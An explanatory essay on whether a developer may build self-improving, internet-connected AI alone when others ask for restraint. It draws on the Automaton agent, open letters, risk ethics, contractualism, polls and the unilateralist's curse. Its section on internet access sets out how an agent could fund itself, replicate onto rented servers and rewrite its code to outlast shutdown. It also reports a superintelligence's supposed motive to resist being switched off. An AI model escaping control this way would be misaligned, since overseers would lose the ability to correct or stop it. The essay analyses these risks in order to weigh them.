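# Building self-improving AI alone when others ask for restraint: can it be justified?

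## The question, and who has asked whom to hold back

Unilateral development means building or releasing a system without the agreement of others whom it could seriously affect. In AI, the developer might be a programmer who puts an autonomous agent online over a weekend or a frontier company, which trains models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Most unilateral development troubles nobody, but it becomes a moral problem when the possible harm is large, hard to undo and likely to fall on people who had no say. An AI system that improves itself while acting on the internet could pose this kind of risk.

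A request for restraint is an appeal to stop, delay or limit a project. It may come from someone with legal power, such as a regulator, or have no legal force, as with an open letter. The hard case is a developer who cannot be forced to comply and sincerely believes the request is mistaken.

### Three degrees of self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good suggested that a sufficiently capable machine could help to design more capable successors. This process is broader than one program rewriting its own code, which is how popular accounts often picture it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) interprets it as a process that can involve a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure. The improvement is recursive if the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. A rising share of work done by AI does not by itself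 show that the improvement is recursive.

Strictly speaking, recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same, with little or no human direction. Researchers use the term much more loosely, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) collects uses that range from a chatbot revising its own answer to systems that conduct AI research by themselves. To judge whether going ahead alone is ethical, it helps to separate three degrees of self-improvement.

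At the lowest degree, an agent edits its own code and tools but not its underlying language model. In work on software agents, the term now often means only this, according to the short history in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026). A well-known example is the system in *Darwin Godel Machine*, which keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests that version on programming benchmarks. An older theoretical design, the Gödel machine, was meant to change itself only after proving that the change would help. Such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes, so the newer system relies on tests instead. An agent that edits only its code and tools can acquire much better tools, but the model that does its reasoning does not improve.

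The middle degree is AI that speeds up human researchers. People still choose the goals and approve the results, while AI helps write research code, plan experiments, tune training settings and design chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes weak loops of this sort as arguably already at work. Some projects fall between the two lower degrees. The agents in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) work on the research process itself, whereas earlier systems had improved only its products.

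The highest degree is the closed loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described it in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* as AI "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It said this had not yet happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

People who argue about self-improvement often have different degrees of it in mind. ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, was due to host a workshop on the subject in April 2026, and the organisers expected more than 500 people. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told the magazine Foom that it was "unconscionable" to treat the matter like an arcane mathematics problem. Mingchen Zhuge, the workshop's main contact, conceded that the organisers could have stressed safety more clearly, but said the field was at an early stage and needed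 a broad range of methods. Krueger was worried about the social consequences of the work, while Zhuge was describing the current methods. People who ask a developer to hold back from the lowest degree of self-improvement are usually relying on a forecast about the highest, and the developer may share their fear but reject the forecast.

### What internet access adds

A program confined to one machine can harm few outsiders while the confinement holds. With internet access, it can earn money, rent computing power, start copies of itself and deal with strangers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how these abilities build on one another. It uses the term "self-sovereign agent" for an AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, without ongoing human involvement in its operation. The paper describes four levels of progress toward such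 a system.

At level 1, a human sponsor pays the bills and can easily end the agent by stopping the process or canceling its credentials. An agent reaches level 2 when it controls its own funds and breaks even, meaning E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is the cost of running it over the same period, including model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. The agent can keep its funds in a cryptocurrency wallet, which is controlled by whoever holds the key, so it needs no bank account in a person's name. The company that hosts a level 2 agent can still shut it down, however much money it has.

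That changes at level 3, where the agent can rent new servers, move its keys and memory to them and resume work. It persists if new copies start faster than anyone can shut down old ones. At level 4 it also rewrites its strategies and code to cope with countermeasures. Qu and colleagues call the result "launch-and-detach" because the system keeps running whether or not its developer still wants it to.

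An agent can harm strangers even if its developer means no harm. If told to maximise revenue, it may discover that spam or phishing pays better than honest work. It may also hire people to do physical tasks. Courts currently look to developers, deployers or operators when software does harm, but after several generations of slightly altered copies, a harmful act becomes difficult to trace to anyone.

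In April 2026 Qu and colleagues did not think that existing agents could do all this. Agents made small errors that built up over long tasks, and their attempts to modify themselves often broke things that had worked before. On a benchmark of freelance projects, even a state-of-the-art agent completed only 2.5 per cent to a professional standard. That figure dates from 2025 and is a poor guide to what agents can do in December 2026. The levels are less dated, and they are directly relevant to requests for restraint. A developer who is persuaded too late can still switch the system off at level 1, but by level 3 the developer has lost the power to comply, so there may be no point in asking.

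### Five developers and four questions

Suppose five developers could each switch on a self-improving system with access to the internet. They have similar skill and have read the same evidence. Four decide against it and ask the fifth to wait. The fifth is neither reckless nor malicious, has listened to the other four, and still believes the system would do a great deal of good. No law gives the four a veto. If the fifth goes ahead, the consequences will affect the other four and a very large number of people whom nobody consulted.

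The example deliberately leaves open how quickly the system would improve, whether the fifth developer could stop it once it was running, and whether somebody else would build the same thing a few months later. Much of the disagreement about the fifth developer is disagreement about these facts.

It is also easy to confuse four questions about what the fifth developer does. One is whether going ahead is morally permitted, and another is whether it is required. Giving a kidney to a stranger, for example, is permitted but not required. A developer who says "this would do enormous good" might mean only that switching the system on is allowed, or might mean that waiting would be wrong because people will die of diseases the system could have cured. The second claim needs a much stronger argument, and good intentions don't provide one.

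Whether going ahead is lawful is also a separate question. Legislators write statutes with older technology in mind, so a developer can do something seriously wrong without breaking the law, or break a law that protects nobody.

Going ahead might instead be merely excusable. To excuse an act is to accept that it was wrong but hold that the person deserves little or no blame, perhaps because they made an honest mistake or were under severe pressure. If the fifth developer studies the evidence carefully and is still mistaken, others may well forgive the error. But an excuse doesn't help a developer who is still deciding, because it presupposes that going ahead is wrong. Executives who say that competition leaves them no choice could be offering a justification (in these conditions, building is right) or an excuse (building is wrong, but anyone in their place would do it), and the two call for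 different replies.

### A small real case: Automaton

On 17 February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced Automaton on X, describing it as the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Wen also called it the birth of superintelligent life. Automaton was not superintelligent, a term that ordinarily describes AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, but it was a real attempt to build an agent that covers its own costs.

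The documentation for Conway Research's *Automaton*, Wen's open-source project, describes an agent that starts by creating a cryptocurrency wallet, obtaining access to a language model and reading a starting instruction from its creator. It then repeats a cycle of thinking, acting and observing the result. It works on a Linux machine and can register web domains and make payments. It can also edit its own source code and install new tools while running. If it prospers, it can rent another server, fund a new wallet, write a starting instruction for a "child" agent and start the child. It moves to a cheaper model as its balance falls, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

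Wen's project included safeguards. The software logs every change so that its creator can audit them, and rate limits slow self-modification. A short "constitution", which the agent is not supposed to be able to edit, puts avoiding harm above the agent's own survival. Shane Tews and Nicoletta Kolpakov doubted that the constitution would hold. In *Web 4.0 and the Accountability Vacuum* (2026), they asked what would enforce it once an agent rewrites its own operating loop or somebody copies and changes the code.

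Automaton belongs to the lowest degree of self-improvement. It relied on other companies' models for its reasoning, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. It could rewrite the code around those models or switch between them, but it could not make them more capable. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, found no breakthrough in any single component. Payment standards, agent wallets and always-on agents already existed, and Wen's contribution was to combine them under the rule that an agent must earn money or stop running.

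Nancy (2026) reports in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment* that more than 18,000 agents registered within days. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that thousands of agents were running and that they used up server credits, loaded $1,000 at a time, within minutes. Wen had reached the limit on personal credit cards trying to keep up, and was vague about which agents made money. The most concrete record comes from vmxd, who reviewed an unnamed code repository with the same pitch as Automaton's in *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*. One user had run that agent for 14 days. It completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 and earned nothing, mostly writing sales proposals for customers who did not exist. A single run proves little about 18,000 agents, but nothing here suggests that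 they generally broke even. An agent that depends on Wen's credit cards to keep running is at level 1, regardless of what its design allows.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected on 19 February. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026), he wrote that it is bad for the world to lengthen the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs, which is how far an AI system can run before people see the results and correct them. He thought that for now this produced "slop" instead of solving useful problems, and that once AI became powerful enough to be truly dangerous, it would maximise the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome". He also pointed out that a supposedly sovereign agent was running on infrastructure from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the fuller quotations in CryptoRank's *‘This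 is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*.

The complaint about slop fits the 14-day run rather well. The warning about irreversible outcomes concerns later, stronger systems, so Automaton's poor earnings do not count against it. The dependence on large companies undermines Wen's talk of sovereignty, but it also complicates Buterin's case, because somebody could still cut the agents off.

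Wen argued that building such agents in the open, where a community can watch them develop, is safer than leaving the work to be done in secret. Nancy quotes two others who defended the experiment on more general grounds. Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx, thought it futile to tell people what not to build. The developer Nader Dabit wanted more crazy experiments and would let the bad ideas die naturally. Dabit's argument is reasonable for a program that halts when its money runs out, but it fails for an agent at level 3, which is a problem because it does not stop on its own.

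Unlike the five developers, Wen had received no request to hold back before release. Buterin objected two days afterward, when the code was already public and anyone could copy it, and taking the original down would not have recalled the copies. The law also gave little guidance. Tews and Kolpakov thought that an agent moving digital dollars without human approval might be carrying out regulated money transmission, and they found no statute that settles who is responsible for a second-generation agent's misconduct.

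### The public requests

The best-known appeals to AI developers came before release, and from far more people. In March 2023 more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "verifiable" but did not explain how anyone would verify it (Fortune, 2023). They said that governments "should step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies refused, and that such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders".

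The second appeal set no time limit. On 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), the non-profit Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute has counted 71,390 signatures. Early signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) includes remarks by another early signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who denied that it was a ban or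 even a moratorium "in the usual sense" and called it simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The statement's wording is stronger than Russell's description, but it names nobody to impose the prohibition or to judge when the conditions are met.

The third came from inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement signed by 1,134 employees of frontier companies when it appeared on 28 July, and by 1,171 on a later count. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means slowing the growth of capability, without stopping development, so that safety work and oversight can keep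 up. Stan (2026) stressed in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted the option to exist later. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic had said in June that such an option would be good for the world.

They turned to a government because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

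So a developer could respect one of these appeals and defy another. A company that kept training at full speed would have ignored the 2023 letter but not violated the July 2026 statement, which contains no request to companies. Under the 2025 statement, the same company could still build anything short of superintelligence. None of the three covers a lone developer in Wen's position, who trains no model and assembles an agent from rented ones.

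## The view that no one may take this risk for everyone else

One moral argument for restraint applies to anyone who could switch on a self-improving system, whether or not a public appeal is addressed to them. The harm could be total and permanent, and the people who would suffer it have not agreed to the risk. On this view the fifth developer must wait, even if no law requires it and the result would probably be good.

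### From near-certain disaster to a modest risk

Some advocates of restraint think disaster is close to certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that a superintelligence built by anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. Their thesis, which the teaching site Ethics Unwrapped quotes, applies to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet", so it covers a lone developer as well as a frontier company.

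The argument starts from how companies make AI. Engineers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well. They do not write its goals into it, and nobody can yet read those numbers well enough to know what goals have formed. A very capable system whose goals differed from its makers' would have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and a reason to stop people from switching it off. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would lose that conflict as surely as the best human chess players now lose to software. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the default outcome as loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system.

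Yudkowsky once told a reporter that AI had a 99.5 per cent chance of killing them, according to the New York Times profile *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). Few arguments in this area support a figure that precise. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and found that its case depends on questions that are still open.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the ethics are simple, because the fifth developer would die with everyone else and going ahead would benefit nobody. The argument from consent is for people who are much less sure. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the fifth developer's system improves itself all the way to superintelligence, and a 1 in 10 chance that a superintelligence would then kill everyone. The overall risk is 1 in 100. These figures are illustrative, and Yudkowsky would find the second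 absurdly low. Even so, 1 in 100 is a large risk to impose on a stranger. An American's chance of dying on the road in a given year is around 1 in 9,000. In a world of eight billion people, a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies carries the same expected deaths as the certain loss of 80 million people.

The fifth developer might reply, correctly, that nobody has established even the 1 per cent. But people do not usually demand proof of danger before they take precautions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. It is much better to delay the flight and find nothing wrong than to take off with a faulty engine. A scientist can reasonably withhold judgement on whether the defect exists while the airline grounds the plane.

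### When a risk wrongs someone

A common way to judge a gamble is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. By that standard, the fifth developer may go ahead whenever the expected benefit to the world exceeds the expected harm. But the calculation leaves out some things that matter to most people. For example, someone might reasonably prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this preference is inconsistent with the calculation, because the second option has the lower expected toll (0.0005 deaths against 0.001).

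It also matters who bears the risk. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, see no moral difference between accepting a serious danger for some gain and exposing someone else to the same danger for the same gain. *Risk Ethics* calls this a problematic feature of the theory. A mountaineer may accept a 1 per cent chance of death to reach a summit, but may not impose that chance on a stranger in order to get there.

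Rights-based theories account for this difference, but small probabilities are a problem for them. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of a rights-violating harm must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. If any chance is too much, driving through a town wrongs everyone who lives there. A numerical cut-off is also hard to defend, because most people do not ordinarily excuse a rights violation for being small. They think that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights.

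Nozick did not find a cut-off for permissible risk, but a 1 in 100 chance of death is well above any plausible one. Someone who points a gun at a passer-by and pulls the trigger, knowing that one chamber in a hundred is loaded, wrongs the passer-by even if the gun doesn't fire. If the true chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, each person would have little more reason to complain about it than about a passing car. So the rights argument depends on the size of the risk, but the risk need not be anywhere near Yudkowsky's figure.

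Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. If they forbid an epileptic to drive, they take away something that nearly everyone else enjoys, and they should make up for the loss. But they owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers. The fifth developer is closer to the Russian roulette player, because switching on a self-improving system is not a normal part of life and the other four have also given it up.

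In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that probability and severity alone do not capture what matters about a risk. He presumes that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, but thinks this right must give way fairly often because social life would otherwise be impossible. He proposes that people may exchange risks. If A may endanger B by driving, then B may endanger A in the same way. People may also exchange different sorts of risk. On this view, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

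The fifth developer's plan fits this badly, because the other four could not safely be given the same permission. If 100 developers each ran one system with an independent 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one of them would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Millions of people can drive and leave almost everyone better off, but a right to risk everyone's life is tolerable only if hardly anyone uses it.

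### Prospects beforehand or harm suffered

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism offers a different test, on which an act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. A contractualist therefore has to answer each person's objection separately, and does not add up small benefits to many people and weigh the total against one person's death.

It is not obvious whether to assess each person's objections before or after the outcome is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism gives the example of Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until a careful driver kills him in an accident. After the accident (ex post), Bob has a powerful objection to any principle that permits driving, since he would have lived longer without cars. Beforehand (ex ante), he had no good reason to object, because his chance of dying that way was tiny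 and he was very likely to gain a great deal. Scanlon favoured the ex post test in 1998 but later moved away from it, as most contractualists have.

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) gives the main defence of judging by prospects. In one of Frick's cases, a virus will kill a large number of children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a permanent disability. The other has a small chance of not working at all, but would otherwise protect a child completely. With so many children, some will almost certainly die if they all receive the second vaccine. It is still the better prospect for each child, so Frick thinks a doctor could justify it to every one of them.

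Aaron James describes a dilemma for contractualists in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If they judge by what actually happens, they can hardly justify the risks that most public policy creates. If they judge only by prospects, it is unclear how they differ from people who just add up costs and benefits. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two approaches by counting both the harm people suffer and the risk they have to live with.

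The choice of test matters less for extinction than for driving. The tests give different answers about driving because somebody in a large city is almost certain to die, while each resident's own chance is tiny. If a catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one, each person's chance of dying is the same as the chance that anyone dies. In the example, both are 1 in 100. If the disaster happens, everyone has Bob's complaint. Even beforehand, everyone has a serious complaint about their prospects, unless the possible benefits to them are very large.

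Whether a risk is judged beforehand or afterwards matters more for smaller disasters. Suppose the system might empty the savings accounts of a million people, more or less at random. Each of eight billion people would face at most a 1 in 8,000 chance of ruin, and beforehand a modest benefit might outweigh that risk. Afterwards, the million people who lost their savings would still have a strong objection.

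Judging a policy by each person's prospects does not always favour restraint either. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines this approach as satisfying the strongest individual claim, where each person's claim depends on what they can expect from the policy, and argues that its implications are hard to accept. A dying patient whom the system might cure could have a stronger claim for going ahead than any healthy person has against it, so the argument that waiting also kills is important here.

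The philosopher Sophia Reibetanz found another difficulty. One hundred workers are in a field with a hidden mine, and only Z, who is not one of them, can disarm it. Disarming it will give Z pneumonia. If Z refuses, the mine will injure one worker, and the injury will be ten times as bad as pneumonia. Each worker has only a 1 per cent chance of being the victim, so each worker's expected loss is a tenth of Z's. If complaints are compared one by one, Z's is the strongest and Z may refuse, which seems wrong. The fifth developer could make a similar complaint about losing years of work, at least if the risk to each stranger were small enough. Comparing complaints this way therefore protects strangers poorly against risks that are small for each of them but enormous in total.

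Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Contractualists find it hard to count this loss, because people who never exist cannot object. The argument from consent does not need to count it, because it can rest on the objections of the eight billion people alive today.

### Driving, flying and self-improving AI

If people may not endanger others without their permission, it seems nobody may drive or fly. Any resident could veto every car in town, which would lead to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns is "a society of stalemates". The principle would forbid nearly everything, so it gives the fifth developer no particular reason to stop.

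The usual reply is that people share both the risks and the benefits of driving. Most people whom cars endanger also benefit from them, the rules apply to everyone, and insurance pays many of the victims. But some people bear the risks of a common activity without benefiting from it. Contractualists discuss an Amish farmer called Jeb, who lives under a flight path, wants nothing from modern life, and dies when debris falls from a passing plane. Their best answer is that Jeb does benefit from a broader principle, which lets people live by their own values even if some of their choices create small risks for others, since the Amish way of life depends on that freedom too.

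This answer works for some AI systems. A money-earning agent like Automaton creates risks of spam, fraud and broken software. People already create such risks every day, and courts and insurers can deal with many of them. Demanding the whole world's consent before anyone releases such an agent would be excessive.

The answer does not work for a system that might end in loss of control. Jeb's compensating benefit is a society in which people can pursue their own goals, and the worst outcome would destroy that society. Nor could anyone insure against it, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the money. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that defenders of everyday risky practices often treat compensation as necessary to justify them. But the paper deals with routine risks, whereas the risks in Frick's cases are large and taken only once. The fifth developer's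 gamble is of Frick's kind, but it lacks the feature that made his vaccine case defensible, which is that all the children would die if nobody acted.

Ordinary practices also become safer because people survive the accidents and learn from them. Before air bags became common around 1990, engineers tested them in many simulated crashes, yet the bags still injured people when they inflated. The engineers studied the real accidents and greatly reduced the injuries. A developer can learn this way from an agent's failed sales pitches or fraudulent emails, but after an irreversible loss of control it would have no chance to build an improved version.

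People can often protect themselves against ordinary risks, too. Scanlon discusses city officials who have to remove hazardous waste. Moving it will release some dangerous chemicals, but leaving it would be worse, so the officials put up barriers and warn residents to stay indoors. This gives residents a fair chance to avoid harm. If the fifth developer gave a similar warning, people would have nowhere to shelter.

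### Whose refusal counts

Everyone the system could seriously harm has some claim to a say, including young children and people who have never heard of AI. But if each of them had a veto, the system could never run, however safe it became, because among eight billion people someone would always object. Advocates of restraint therefore need a weaker rule than unanimous agreement.

For contractualists, an objection blocks an act if it is reasonable, which they judge by what people in that position generally have reason to want rather than by one person's unusual tastes. Somebody who refuses to let any computer exist cannot stop the fifth developer by objecting, but somebody who does not want a 1 per cent chance of dying for another person's project has a reason that nearly everyone shares. The developer must answer that reason by reducing the risk or showing that it is much smaller than people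 fear, not just by saying that the project is important.

The fifth developer can fairly point out that nobody elected the other four. They have no more right to speak for humanity than the fifth does, and their request to wait also affects people they never consulted. But the fifth is claiming a greater power, because if it is wrong to switch the system on, nobody may ever get to reconsider. People may die because of a mistaken delay, but somebody can still switch the system on next year.

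Unanimous consent is out of reach, so a developer might look for a substitute. Elections provide one for many risks. People who voted against a government can fairly be asked to accept the power station it approves near their homes, partly because they had an equal vote and can remove the government later. But removing a government cannot undo permanent damage, and voters in one country cannot consent on behalf of another. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants humanity as a whole to decide whether to build systems much more capable than people, but no institution exists through which it could do so.

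Compensation is a better substitute when the harm is limited. Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems, so they would pay for damage even if they had been careful. This would give victims of a large fraud a remedy and developers a reason to take care beforehand. It would do little about the worst case, because developers cannot lose more than they own. The threat of a lawsuit is no stronger when they put everyone at risk than when they risk only enough damage to bankrupt themselves.

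A developer could also promise everyone a share in the benefits, such as free medicines or a portion of the profits. That would improve each person's prospects and meet part of Hansson's condition, provided that people could enforce the promise. But the developer would still be making the choice for everyone. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would help, and most people would want at least as much respect from a developer they don't know.

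### What opinion polls can and cannot show

Polling suggests that most Americans would not readily consent to the fifth developer's decision. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 US adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Asked about the pace of AI development in the United States, 64 per cent of respondents called it "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said "too fast", as did 54 per cent of Republicans. The poll's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

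The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, is closer to the fifth developer's case. When asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38 per cent of Americans said they were very concerned, 35 per cent somewhat concerned, 14 per cent not so concerned and 11 per cent not concerned at all. However, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous agents. Eighty-six per cent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

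Consent is permission for a particular thing, given with a fair idea of what it involves. Quinnipiac's respondents had no particular system to consider, so their answers could neither give nor refuse consent. People can also be concerned about something and still agree to it, as a patient may before surgery. Moreover, a majority cannot waive other people's objections. If 64 per cent of Americans had wanted AI to move faster, the fifth developer would still have lacked the consent of the remaining 36 per cent.

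Wording also affects the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they have one. For example, 37 per cent did so when Pew Research Center asked whether AI made them more excited or more concerned. In another Pew survey, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 per cent said AI was moving too fast, 2 per cent said it was moving too slowly, and 16 per cent were not sure. Almost the same share said "too fast" in the AP-NORC poll, so at least that finding does not depend on one questionnaire.

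Americans are only about 4 per cent of the people whom a global catastrophe would kill. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of 37 countries surveyed by Gallup, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. This is a reason not to treat American opinion as the world's, although people can like AI without accepting a risk of extinction. Even people who want caution disagree about who should exercise it for them. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 8 in 10 US voters favoured careful development, but 28 per cent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent the state governments and 24 per cent Congress.

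Polls are more useful against a developer who claims that people would agree if asked. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for how US companies should handle the pace of AI development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. A developer who claims these people would agree has to explain why they would accept a system that four other developers have decided not to switch on.

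## The view that disagreement is itself a reason to hold back

Even if the other four developers' consent does not matter, the fifth has a reason to take their refusal seriously. They are as skilled and well informed as the fifth, so one obvious explanation for their refusal is that the fifth has overrated the system. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue more generally, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, that when any one of several people can start a project that affects everyone, harmful projects go ahead too often, even if each person cares only about the common good. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

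One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two to hunt and to remind him of home, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. It took only one landowner to introduce them, no matter how many others thought it was a bad idea.

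### Why more developers means more mistakes

Suppose N developers could each switch on the same system. Its true value to the world is V, which is positive if the system would do more good than harm and negative if it would do more harm. Nobody knows V, so each developer estimates it and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals V plus a random error. The errors are independent and as likely to be too low as too high, so no developer is biased.

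If V is negative, a developer wrongly goes ahead only when the error is large enough to push the estimate above zero. When V is −1, for example, that takes an error of more than 1. Let F be the cumulative distribution of the errors, so that F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. Each developer then holds back with probability F(−V), and all N of them hold back with probability F(−V)ᴺ. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

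P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Bostrom and colleagues draw errors from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For V = −1, F(1) is about 0.84, so a single developer goes ahead by mistake about 16 per cent of the time. Although each developer's error rate stays the same as the group grows, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to about 50 per cent with four developers, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with twenty.

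When few developers could build a project, a worse one is less likely to go ahead, because a developer has to make a bigger error to think it good. If V is −2, the chance that at least one developer goes ahead is 11 per cent with five developers, but 90 per cent with a hundred. This matters for AI because only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, while a great many people can assemble an agent from rented models.

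When V is +1, the opposite mistake of leaving the system off happens only if all five developers underrate it, which is about once in 10,000 cases. The group therefore leans heavily towards going ahead, even though no individual developer does.

### What it means to be the only optimist

Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. Bidders who want the same item each estimate its value, and whoever has the highest estimate wins. Even if the average estimate is accurate, the highest is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay. In the model above, the most optimistic of five developers overrates the system by 1.16 on average. An experienced bidder allows for this by basing the bid on what the item would be worth if everyone else had valued it less.

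A developer can reason in the same way. Its decision to go ahead makes a difference only if nobody else goes ahead, so it should estimate the system's value assuming that all the others have judged it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much this should raise the threshold for going ahead. They assume that V comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so good and bad projects are equally likely at the outset. They also assume that the errors in the developers' estimates are independent and standard normal, and that all the developers know this and use the same threshold. If there is only one developer, it should then go ahead on any estimate above 0, but the best threshold is 0.54 with two developers and 1 with four.

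The extra caution rarely blocks a beneficial system. When four developers use a threshold of 1, the chance that one of them switches on a system worth −1 falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. A system worth +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time.

Those thresholds are for developers who do not know what the others have decided. The fifth developer knows that the other four refused. Suppose that each of them did so because its own estimate was below zero, and that the fifth's estimate is +1. On the same assumptions, the fifth should now expect the system to be worth about −0.5. Going ahead would look worthwhile only if the fifth's own estimate were above roughly 3.3, which is very high for a model in which most projects are worth between −1 and +1.

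Nobody can measure a real AI system on this scale, so 3.3 can't be used as a test. The result also depends on why the four refused, so the fifth developer needs to ask them. If they had already raised their thresholds to allow for the curse, some may have held back even though they thought the system was mildly beneficial, which would make their refusals weaker evidence against it.

### Three ways to correct the error

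Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. People who are acting for the common good, and who could each start or block a project alone, should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the group's overall bias if everyone did the same. There are three ways to do this.

The developers can start by deliberating together, which takes into account how strongly each of them feels in a way that a simple vote does not. Suppose four developers estimate the value of going ahead at −0.1 and the fifth estimates it at +1. The average is +0.12, so the group should go ahead, even though four of its members initially opposed it. Deliberation is not always possible, because people may not know who else could act and some information is too dangerous to share. Even after a long discussion, well-informed people often still disagree.

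A developer can also correct their own belief without waiting for agreement. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions must agree once their conclusions are common knowledge. But real people start from different assumptions, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculations the threshold method requires. In practice, a developer might lower an optimistic estimate by a rough amount.

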